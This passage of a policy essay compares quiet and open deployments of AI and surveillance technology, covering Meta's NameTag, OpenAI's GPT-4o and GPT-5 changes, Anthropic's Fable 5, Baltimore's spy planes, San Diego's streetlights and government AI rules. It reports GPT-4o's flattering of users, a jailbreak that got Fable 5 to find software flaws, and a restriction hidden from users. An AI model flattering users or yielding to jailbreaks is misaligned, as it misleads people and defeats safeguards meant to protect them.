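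Part of this defence is fair, because software companies often ship unfinished features switched off, and the feature could not identify anyone while it was unavailable to users. Companies also explore ideas by building them, so the code does not prove that Meta had decided to launch. But neither Stone nor Bosworth denied that the code was there, and Bosworth did not explain what was misleading. Meta also left ten of WIRED's questions unanswered, including whether it had already created the database of faces that the feature would need.

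Meta did not explain the removal either. According to the headline on Constantin's article, the company denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report, but the article itself says only that Meta did not answer when asked whether it had already planned the removal. The removal came a day after the report, so it was very probably a response. Meta would not say whether the feature would return, so the removal may not be permanent.

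NameTag is weaker evidence about concealment than Fable, because Meta launched no similar feature openly for comparison. The groups that wrote to Meta opposed face recognition in glasses however Meta introduced it. The order of events is still informative. Meta left the code in place after the memo leaked, after 64 groups sent a critical letter and after more than 70 made a demand, then removed it a day after WIRED found it. The reason may be that the groups were asking Meta to give up a plan, while WIRED had evidence that contradicted the impression Meta had been giving the public. But the code was also easy to remove, which may explain the speed just as well.

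Exposure may harm Meta in ways that go beyond its reputation. Constantin reports that Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts used the episode to argue for stronger privacy law, shortly after the state's House of Representatives unanimously passed a bill that would let users sue. EFF also argued for stronger privacy law. Such a law would apply to Meta's competitors too, including any that had been open about what they were selling.

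### Changes that users noticed for themselves

Users could see for themselves that OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 was flattering them, so nobody had to leak it. According to OpenAI's account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers could voice their concern but did not change the outcome, and the users whose good ratings did influence it didn't know what they were helping to decide.

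OpenAI promised to tell users about future updates to ChatGPT's models, whether or not it thought them subtle, and to explain the updates' known limitations. The company had misjudged which changes people would care about, and this promise means it no longer has to make that judgement. This is a good principle for any deployer, because people who change a product are badly placed to guess how the change will feel to someone who relies on it.

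OpenAI heavily publicised the launch of GPT-5, which it introduced in a live broadcast on 7 August 2025. But it surprised people the same day by removing GPT-4o and several other models from the options most ChatGPT users had. Many complained that they had lost a model they relied on for work or, in some cases, for company. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying users would get GPT-4o back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

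It makes more sense to classify each change in a launch as quiet or open than to classify the whole launch, because a single launch can contain dozens of changes and a deployer can be open about all but one. GPT-5 would count as an open launch, but people minded the part that OpenAI had not warned them about. Similarly, Anthropic's launch post for Fable explained three filters and left out the fourth.

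OpenAI kept Altman's promise when it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, announcing the date about two weeks beforehand. Devoted users protested, as they had when OpenAI removed the model without warning the first time, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. The comparison is limited because the second removal affected far fewer people. By 2026, OpenAI said about 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, and those who remained were probably the most attached to it.

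Meta also withdrew an AI feature from Instagram within days in July 2026. A quick withdrawal doesn't show what people objected to, and a company that removes a feature never finds out whether the public would have accepted it with proper notice. Anthropic's response was more informative because the company kept the restriction but stopped hiding it.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the better-documented cases on the three criteria from procedural justice research. It lists Fable's visible and hidden restrictions separately.

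| Case | Voice before the change | Neutrality | Transparency | Who revealed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's cybersecurity and biology filters | Outside experts tested them, but the public had no say | Anthropic applied them to everyone except approved partners | Anthropic explained them at launch and notified users each time | Anthropic | Anthropic kept them and promised to make them more precise |
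| Fable 5's hidden limit on AI development | Anthropic interviewed its own models | Critics said it favoured Anthropic's own research | One paragraph of the system card, and no notice to users | Anthropic, and then readers who publicised the paragraph | Anthropic made it visible but kept the restriction |
| Meta's NameTag | Meta offered none, though groups wrote to it | The memo timed the launch to avoid opponents | Meta called the feature undecided and did not mention the code | A leak to The New York Times, and then WIRED | Meta removed the code a day after WIRED's report |
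| OpenAI's GPT-4o update | Expert testers had doubts, and OpenAI overrode them | Good ratings from a small group of users outweighed those doubts | OpenAI did not announce it in advance | Users who noticed the flattery | OpenAI reversed it and promised to announce subtle changes |
| GPT-5's replacement of older models | None | OpenAI put a simpler product ahead of attachment to older models | OpenAI publicised the new model but gave no warning of the removal | OpenAI, on the day | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users |

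None of these rollouts was openly contested in the full sense. Anthropic's visible filters come close on transparency, but users first heard the details on the day the filters took effect. The restricted release of Mythos Preview became public only after partners had used the model for weeks. The cases can therefore show that developers got into trouble by being quiet, but not how a developer would fare if it gave the public a real chance to object.

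### The deployments nobody found

Like any record of quiet deployments, the table leaves out the ones that nobody discovered. This selection bias can be large, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies make 100 changes quietly and announce another 100. Ten of the quiet changes are discovered, and eight of those cause an outcry. Twenty of the announced changes also cause an outcry. A researcher who can study only the known cases finds that 80% of quiet changes caused an outcry, compared with 20% of announced ones. But only 8 of all 100 quiet changes caused an outcry, so they were less than half as likely as announced changes to get a company into trouble. Someone advising a company on its reputation would draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate list of scandals.

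Evidence about open rollouts also has selection bias, because reporters seldom write about announcements that upset nobody. But a researcher could still collect a company's release notes and count how many of the announced changes led to complaints, which is impossible for quiet changes that stayed secret.

The known cases are the ones that were easiest to find. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery. WIRED could find NameTag because Meta had put the code on people's phones, where outsiders could examine it. Outsiders learned of the hidden Fable safeguard because Anthropic had written about it. A developer that changed a model on its own servers without saying so, in a way users could not easily notice, would leave no such evidence. The missing cases probably include many trivial changes, and may include some that people would mind a great deal.

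Researchers can reduce the problem without solving it. Comparing the visible and hidden parts of a single launch helps, because both reach the public together and the researcher does not have to guess at missing launches. Evidence that outsiders gather on a fixed schedule would help more. An auditor who examines a developer every year, as Illinois will require from 2028, could find quiet deployments whether or not they had caused a scandal.

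A second difficulty is that, even in the known cases, almost all the evidence of lost legitimacy consists of angry posts, articles and letters, whose writers are not a representative sample of the public. After the NameTag story, Horne's article included a reader poll in which 68% of the 69 votes were for "Oh hell no!" The voters had all chosen to read about face recognition in smart glasses and then to vote, so the poll shows that some readers disliked the idea, but not how many people in general did.

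Experts were divided about Fable too, and most of its users had probably never heard of page 13. Goldman also quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, who did not focus on the restrictions and wrote that the model outperformed nearly every other public model he had used. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher, praised the release and complained only that its safeguards triggered too easily, but he had joined Anthropic the month before.

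Silence is no better as evidence, because people who have not heard of NameTag cannot be counted as content with it. A fair test of public opinion would ask a representative sample the same questions before and after a concealed deployment is exposed, and would ask separately whether people object to the capability and to the concealment. Companies often run similar surveys about their brands, but they have little reason to publish one that shows how much a cover-up damaged their reputation.

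Online anger matters to companies, whatever most people think, because it comes disproportionately from researchers, journalists, campaigners and lawmakers, who can cause companies problems. The hidden Fable safeguard could have affected the work of a few thousand people at most, and probably far fewer, but they got Anthropic to change it in little more than a day. The many people whom a stranger's glasses might one day identify had to wait for reporters and advocacy groups to act for them, and Meta took four months after the memo leaked to remove the code.

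## What happened when governments deployed quietly or openly

Companies rarely launch the same capability both secretly and openly, but two American cities have come close. Baltimore's police flew surveillance planes in secret in 2016, then flew them again in 2020 after announcing the plan. San Diego's police used cameras in streetlights that the city had promoted as energy savers, and later had to win public votes to keep using such cameras. In each city, the technology stayed much the same while the procedure changed. Because both cities began quietly, some of the opposition to the open version may have been anger left over from the secrecy.

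### Baltimore's planes

In January 2016 Baltimore's police began working with Persistent Surveillance Systems, an Ohio company whose planes carry cameras that photograph a large part of a city every second. Linderman (2016), in *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city*, reported that a plane flew about 100 times over eight months and took more than a million pictures. The police did not initially tell the mayor, city council or other elected officials. Bloomberg Businessweek exposed the flights in August, and the police stopped them after an outcry.

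The police kept such poor records that it is unclear whether footage from the flights helped close one of roughly 100 murder cases, according to Baltimore Sun reporting cited by the Pulitzer Center. Elected officials who did not know about the planes could not have asked for a proper evaluation.

In 2018 the company's founder, Ross McNutt, campaigned unsuccessfully to bring the planes back, Baltimore Fishbowl reported. In an October 2019 poll of 500 residents, 74% said they would generally support aerial surveillance, according to Governing. A foundation that had promoted the planes paid for the poll, and The Appeal criticised the poll's wording for leaving out the harm surveillance could do. The police commissioner, Michael Harrison, had said there was too little evidence that the planes worked, but in December 2019 he announced a six-month pilot to test them.

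According to the Fourth Circuit's ruling in the later lawsuit, *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the police held one public meeting, on 11 March 2020. The pandemic forced them to cancel two others, so they streamed their presentation on Facebook instead, the second time on 30 March. The city's Board of Estimates approved the contract two days later. A private foundation, Arnold Ventures, paid for the pilot, and the police enlisted outside institutions to evaluate it.

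The planes flew from 1 May to 31 October and could photograph roughly 90% of the city for about 12 hours a day. Each person appeared as a single pixel, but analysts could follow a pixel from a crime scene to wherever it went next.

For *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (2020), Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues surveyed 844 residents in June and July. Of these, 55% supported the programme and 27% did not. Six in ten had heard of it, but only 7% of those had learned of it directly from the police. Among people who opposed the programme or were unsure, 54% cited privacy and 40% said they did not know enough to support it. The figures are rough because the response rate was only 5.2% and the sample was older and better educated than the city's population.

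These polls give some support to the view that people judge mainly by results. Residents had learned three years earlier that the police had secretly filmed them, yet more of them supported the planes than opposed them. Neither poll covers 2016, though, so it is unclear how much the secrecy reduced support. The drop from 74% to 55% does not show that support fell, because the questions and samples differed. *Community Perceptions, Concerns for Privacy, and Support for Law Enforcement Use* (Nader, Wasileski and Poteyeva, 2025), a later analysis of Baltimore survey data, found that people's views of police legitimacy and bias affected their support for the planes. If the secret flights lowered trust in the police, they probably also made the 2020 pilot harder to defend.

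Part of the open pilot was also hidden. Harrison had told the Board of Estimates that the company would delete unanalysed images after 45 days, but auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that it kept every image from the first three months and most of the later ones. The survey's researchers counted it as true that the planes could not track people in real time, and only 21% of respondents who knew of the programme agreed. The contract allowed real-time help in emergencies, so respondents who doubted the claim were closer to the truth than the researchers.

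Local activists sued three weeks before the first flight. A district judge and then a panel of appeals judges sided with the police. In December 2020 Brandon Scott, who had voted against the contract, became mayor, and in February 2021 the city cancelled it. The police and the company deleted all but 14.2% of the images, keeping those tied to about 200 cases. In June the full appeals court held that using the data without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The vote was 8 to 7, according to the ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*.

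Both programmes ended, but the open one allowed judges to decide whether the police had the right to run it at all. The secret flights had involved much the same constitutional question, which nobody affected could raise while they lasted. Announcing the pilot gave opponents time to sue, but the planes still flew for their full six months in 2020. The city decided not to continue after mixed results, an audit and opposition from the mayor.

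### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego's city council unanimously approved new streetlights in December 2016. The ordinance described "energy efficient advanced controlled street lights" and unspecified advanced technologies, according to a report from the city attorney's office (City of San Diego, 2020). In 2017, the city began installing 3,200 lights with sensors and cameras as part of a roughly $30 million project. A fact sheet told residents that the lights would collect no personally identifiable information (City of San Diego, 2018).

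The police gained exclusive access to the video. According to the city attorney's report, they had no part in choosing where the cameras went, so the lights probably did not begin as a disguised police project. Tech Policy Press argues that police use was foreseeable from the contract, but that there was no watchdog to point this out in time. Although anyone could in principle have known, councillors were still asking in 2020 what their predecessors had been told.

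The city held a public meeting on the lights in September 2019, well after installation had started. Police used the footage to investigate killings and sexual assaults, and also vandalism and looting during the 2020 protests (The Next Web, 2020). In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”* describes this as a breach of assurances that police would use the cameras only for serious offences. The council blocked further funding. In September 2020 the mayor, Kevin Faulconer, ordered the sensors turned off until the council passed rules for surveillance technology, and he blamed the council for delaying those rules (Smart Cities Dive, 2020).

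Switching them off proved difficult because a private company, Ubicquia, now ran the system. Its chief executive offered to keep giving the police free access. Voice of San Diego (2020) observed that the network became exclusively a crime-fighting tool after the council stopped paying for it. The city therefore lost the traffic and parking data it had promised residents, while police use, which it had not told them about, continued.

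San Diego's TRUST Ordinance, adopted in 2022, requires city departments to get the council's approval to use surveillance technologies and to report on them every year to the council and a Privacy Advisory Board. In August 2023 the council approved cameras and licence plate readers on 500 streetlights, this time with their police purpose publicly known, despite objections from many of the activists who had fought the original network, according to Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023).

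In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) found that neither the police nor the supplier, Flock, was complying with the ordinance, and urged the council to stop using the plate readers until the police made a series of changes. A council committee unanimously set the recommendation aside a week later, according to 10News. The full council then heard from hundreds of residents, most of whom opposed the readers. After nearly six hours of comment and discussion, it approved the cameras 6 to 2 and the readers 5 to 3, KPBS (2025) reported.

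The objectors did change some things, though this looks like the consultation without influence that critics complain of. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reported that the police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and the police chief said they had expanded audits and tightened data-sharing rules. The council must also review the technology every year. In the 2026 budget vote, four councillors tried to cancel the contract and fell one vote short, according to Voice of San Diego. Opponents have lost repeatedly, but they can force a vote and are much closer to winning one than when the council unanimously approved the original lights.

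The San Diego case is weak evidence about public opinion, because people who sit through a six-hour meeting are not typical residents, but it is better evidence about whether a deployment lasts. The quietly expanded network lost its funding as soon as the police use became a scandal. The openly approved one has survived an adverse report, a hostile crowd and a budget fight, though the police accepted limits in return.

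### New Orleans's live alerts

New Orleans already had a public rule when its police began using live face recognition. In 2022 the city council allowed officers to use the technology to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, and required them to report how they used it. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that police had been getting automatic alerts for about two years from cameras run by a private nonprofit, Project NOLA. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and sent a message to officers' phones when it found a match. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick had paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared, until the department could be sure they complied with the ordinance.

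This case is worse than San Diego's, first because New Orleans's elected representatives had already debated face recognition and set limits, so secret use put those limits in doubt. San Diego had no surveillance ordinance when its police started using the streetlights. The second reason is that the New Orleans cameras belonged to a private group, so there were none of the usual public records of a city purchase that might have revealed the program. The pause stopped the alerts to officers, but the nonprofit kept its cameras.

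A publicly debated rule about secrecy can still fail if nobody checks that officials follow it. New Orleans relied on the police to report their own use of face recognition, but they did not report its alerts as the city council had intended. In Baltimore, outside auditors had been given access, which allowed them to discover that the police were keeping images for too long.

### An exam algorithm that the public was asked about

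England's exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted on the grading algorithm it used in 2020 but still abandoned it. The government had cancelled exams because of the pandemic, so teachers submitted the grade they expected for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual's model then calculated how many of each grade a school should get, based largely on the school's past results, and assigned the grades in rank order. A strong student could therefore miss a top grade because earlier students at the school had rarely earned one.

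Ofqual consulted on its approach for two weeks in April and received more than 12,000 responses, most of them favourable to its main aims. When A-level results came out on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered about 39% of teachers' grades. Students protested, and within four days the government and Ofqual had abandoned the algorithm's grades and let students have their teachers' grades where those were higher.

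This is good evidence that outcome favourability can outweigh a consultation. It is weaker evidence that procedure does not matter, because in April Ofqual had asked people whether grades should be comparable with previous years', which sounds reasonable to almost anyone. They could not see then that they would lose a university place because of the method. The Royal Statistical Society had offered experts to help with the model, but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted them to sign. Ofqual published the full technical details only on results day, and disagreeing with a teacher's ranking was not sufficient grounds for an appeal.

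If Ofqual had shown schools their provisional grades in July, the same objections would probably have come up while it could still change the model. Stockholm's congestion charge went better partly because drivers lived with it for months before voting on it. English students had to give their views before they knew how the decision would affect them.

### Registers of government AI

A public AI register is an online list of the AI systems a government uses, with a short entry on each. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first to publish one. Registers directly counter quiet deployment because residents and reporters can look up a system without waiting for a leak.

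Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which came from 42 federal organisations. Each entry lists the system's purpose, main users, developer, data sources, stage of development and results, and whether it uses personal information. About 86% of the systems are for internal use by public servants, and 21.4% use personal information. Some systems have serious consequences. The border agency's SSAName3, for example, flags travellers and goods as high risk and draws on 28 separate collections of personal data.

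The omissions matter more to someone who wants to object. Nearly a quarter of entries in the Canadian government's AI register do not specify what data the system uses. Few entries cover how staff are trained, what errors a system makes or how officials should weigh its output against their own judgement. Many describe tasks that are bound to produce mistakes, such as classifying documents, without mentioning mistakes. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and a reader cannot tell from the register whether the missing ones use no AI or have not listed it.

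Das and colleagues call the result "visibility without contestability". A traveller whom border officers keep stopping can read the entry for SSAName3 and still not know whether the software flagged them, what in their records raised the score, or whether an officer ever overruled it. They could complain through the ordinary channels but would have little to put in the complaint. To challenge a decision, a person needs to know that a system influenced it, what reason it supplied and who must respond. A software inventory provides none of this because its entries describe tools, not individual decisions.

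Das and colleagues studied how the government describes its systems, not how the systems perform, and other researchers might have coded some entries differently. In criticizing the register, they also understate one of its uses. They found that 44% of the systems were still in development, so a union or advocacy group that read the register could object to some of them before they went into use. That would be an improvement on Baltimore in 2016, even though the government would have no duty to reply.

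Another Canadian rule comes closer to individual decisions. Since 2019, a federal directive has required agencies to assess how an automated decision system is likely to affect people's rights before using it. The register would be much more useful if each entry linked to its assessment and to a named place to appeal.

### What US agencies must tell people

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required agencies using AI that affected people's rights to consult the groups affected, notify people when the AI contributed to a decision against them, and offer human review. Abiri presents the memorandum as a sign that regulators had begun to write the conditions of legitimacy into their rules. But in April 2025 OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which is meant to speed up federal adoption of AI.

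The new memorandum, M-25-21, keeps much of the old structure. For "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and give people a way to seek human review or appeal. They must also publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. The requirements for advance consultation and notice are weaker. Agencies have to seek feedback from users and the public only where appropriate, and OMB dropped the separate duty to notify people adversely affected by a system. Agency officials can also waive the safeguards, though they must publish a summary of the waivers.

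Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal, since people rarely appeal against a system they do not know about. The inventory only partly makes up for this, for the same reasons as in Canada. A memorandum is also easy to change. OMB withdrew the 2024 safeguards about a year after issuing them, without a vote in Congress, while San Diego's council would have to repeal its ordinance in public.

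### Claude in military targeting

OMB's memorandum does not cover national security systems, where federal use of AI has the most at stake. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, over-reliance on AI and a failure to heed warnings, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

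Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision on strikes and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. The public is less able to find out than the supplier, and the Pentagon still had not released its findings by 26 November.

The government could publish its rules for using targeting software, even if no military can sensibly be required to announce its targets, or the software that picks them, before a strike. Some of those rules became public only because the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then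 told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which no government had done to a US business before. Anthropic has challenged the label in court.

So one company could contest the rule, with serious consequences for itself, while everyone else learned of it from the outside. Citizens had to judge the limits on military AI from a contract dispute in which both sides had their own interests.

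### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department publicly confirmed the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control bureau, defended it before a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). Although the government was withdrawing a capability rather than introducing one, the people affected had the same interest in knowing why and being able to object.

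The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The letter became public only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military use.

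Anthropic lost customers and revenue, so its account needs checking, but its description of the trigger matches the reporting. Researchers at Amazon, one of its largest investors, had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to officials on a call about something else. A source close to Anthropic told them that the government then gave the company 90 minutes to act. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from rivals, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100 security professionals had argued in an open letter that models like Fable were good at such work but not uniquely good.

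Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, had made the assessment, but in S&P Global's account he did not describe its findings. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the order. Kessler said this kind of letter did not require their review.

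The best defence of the order is that it had to be issued quickly. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as officials feared, announcing it and inviting comments would have helped attackers, much as early notice of Mythos Preview would have. That would justify acting first and explaining later. But the department's explanation was still thin when it lifted the controls on 30 June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

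The missing explanation mattered more because officials had other reasons to act against Anthropic. Besides the Pentagon dispute, Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos after the administration had approved an earlier list. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A company named in other reports has denied such ties. The National Security Agency was also pressing for export controls before Fable came out. These concerns could be a better reason for the order than the jailbreak, or they could suggest that the jailbreak was a pretext. Published reasons would have let outsiders tell which was true and made it easier to answer the suspicion that the administration was punishing a critic.

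Anthropic could contest the order. It sent technical staff to Washington and won back access after about two and a half weeks by building a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Its customers had much less say. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, so that suit never produced a ruling on whether the order was lawful. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department what standard it had applied, whether rival models would meet it, and whether Anthropic had been given the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They requested answers by 26 June.

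In its statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The principle is sound, and the experience of Baltimore and San Diego supports it, although Anthropic was an awkward advocate for transparency, having apologised that week for hiding one of Fable's restrictions from users. Warrant requirements and surveillance ordinances let courts and councils stop officials who exceed their powers, and they apply to every police chief. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

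That way of making policy can affect companies that never receive a letter. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so officials may object before launch, when an objection would disrupt fewer people. Neither the order nor Anthropic's promise requires anyone to tell the public that officials objected, or why.
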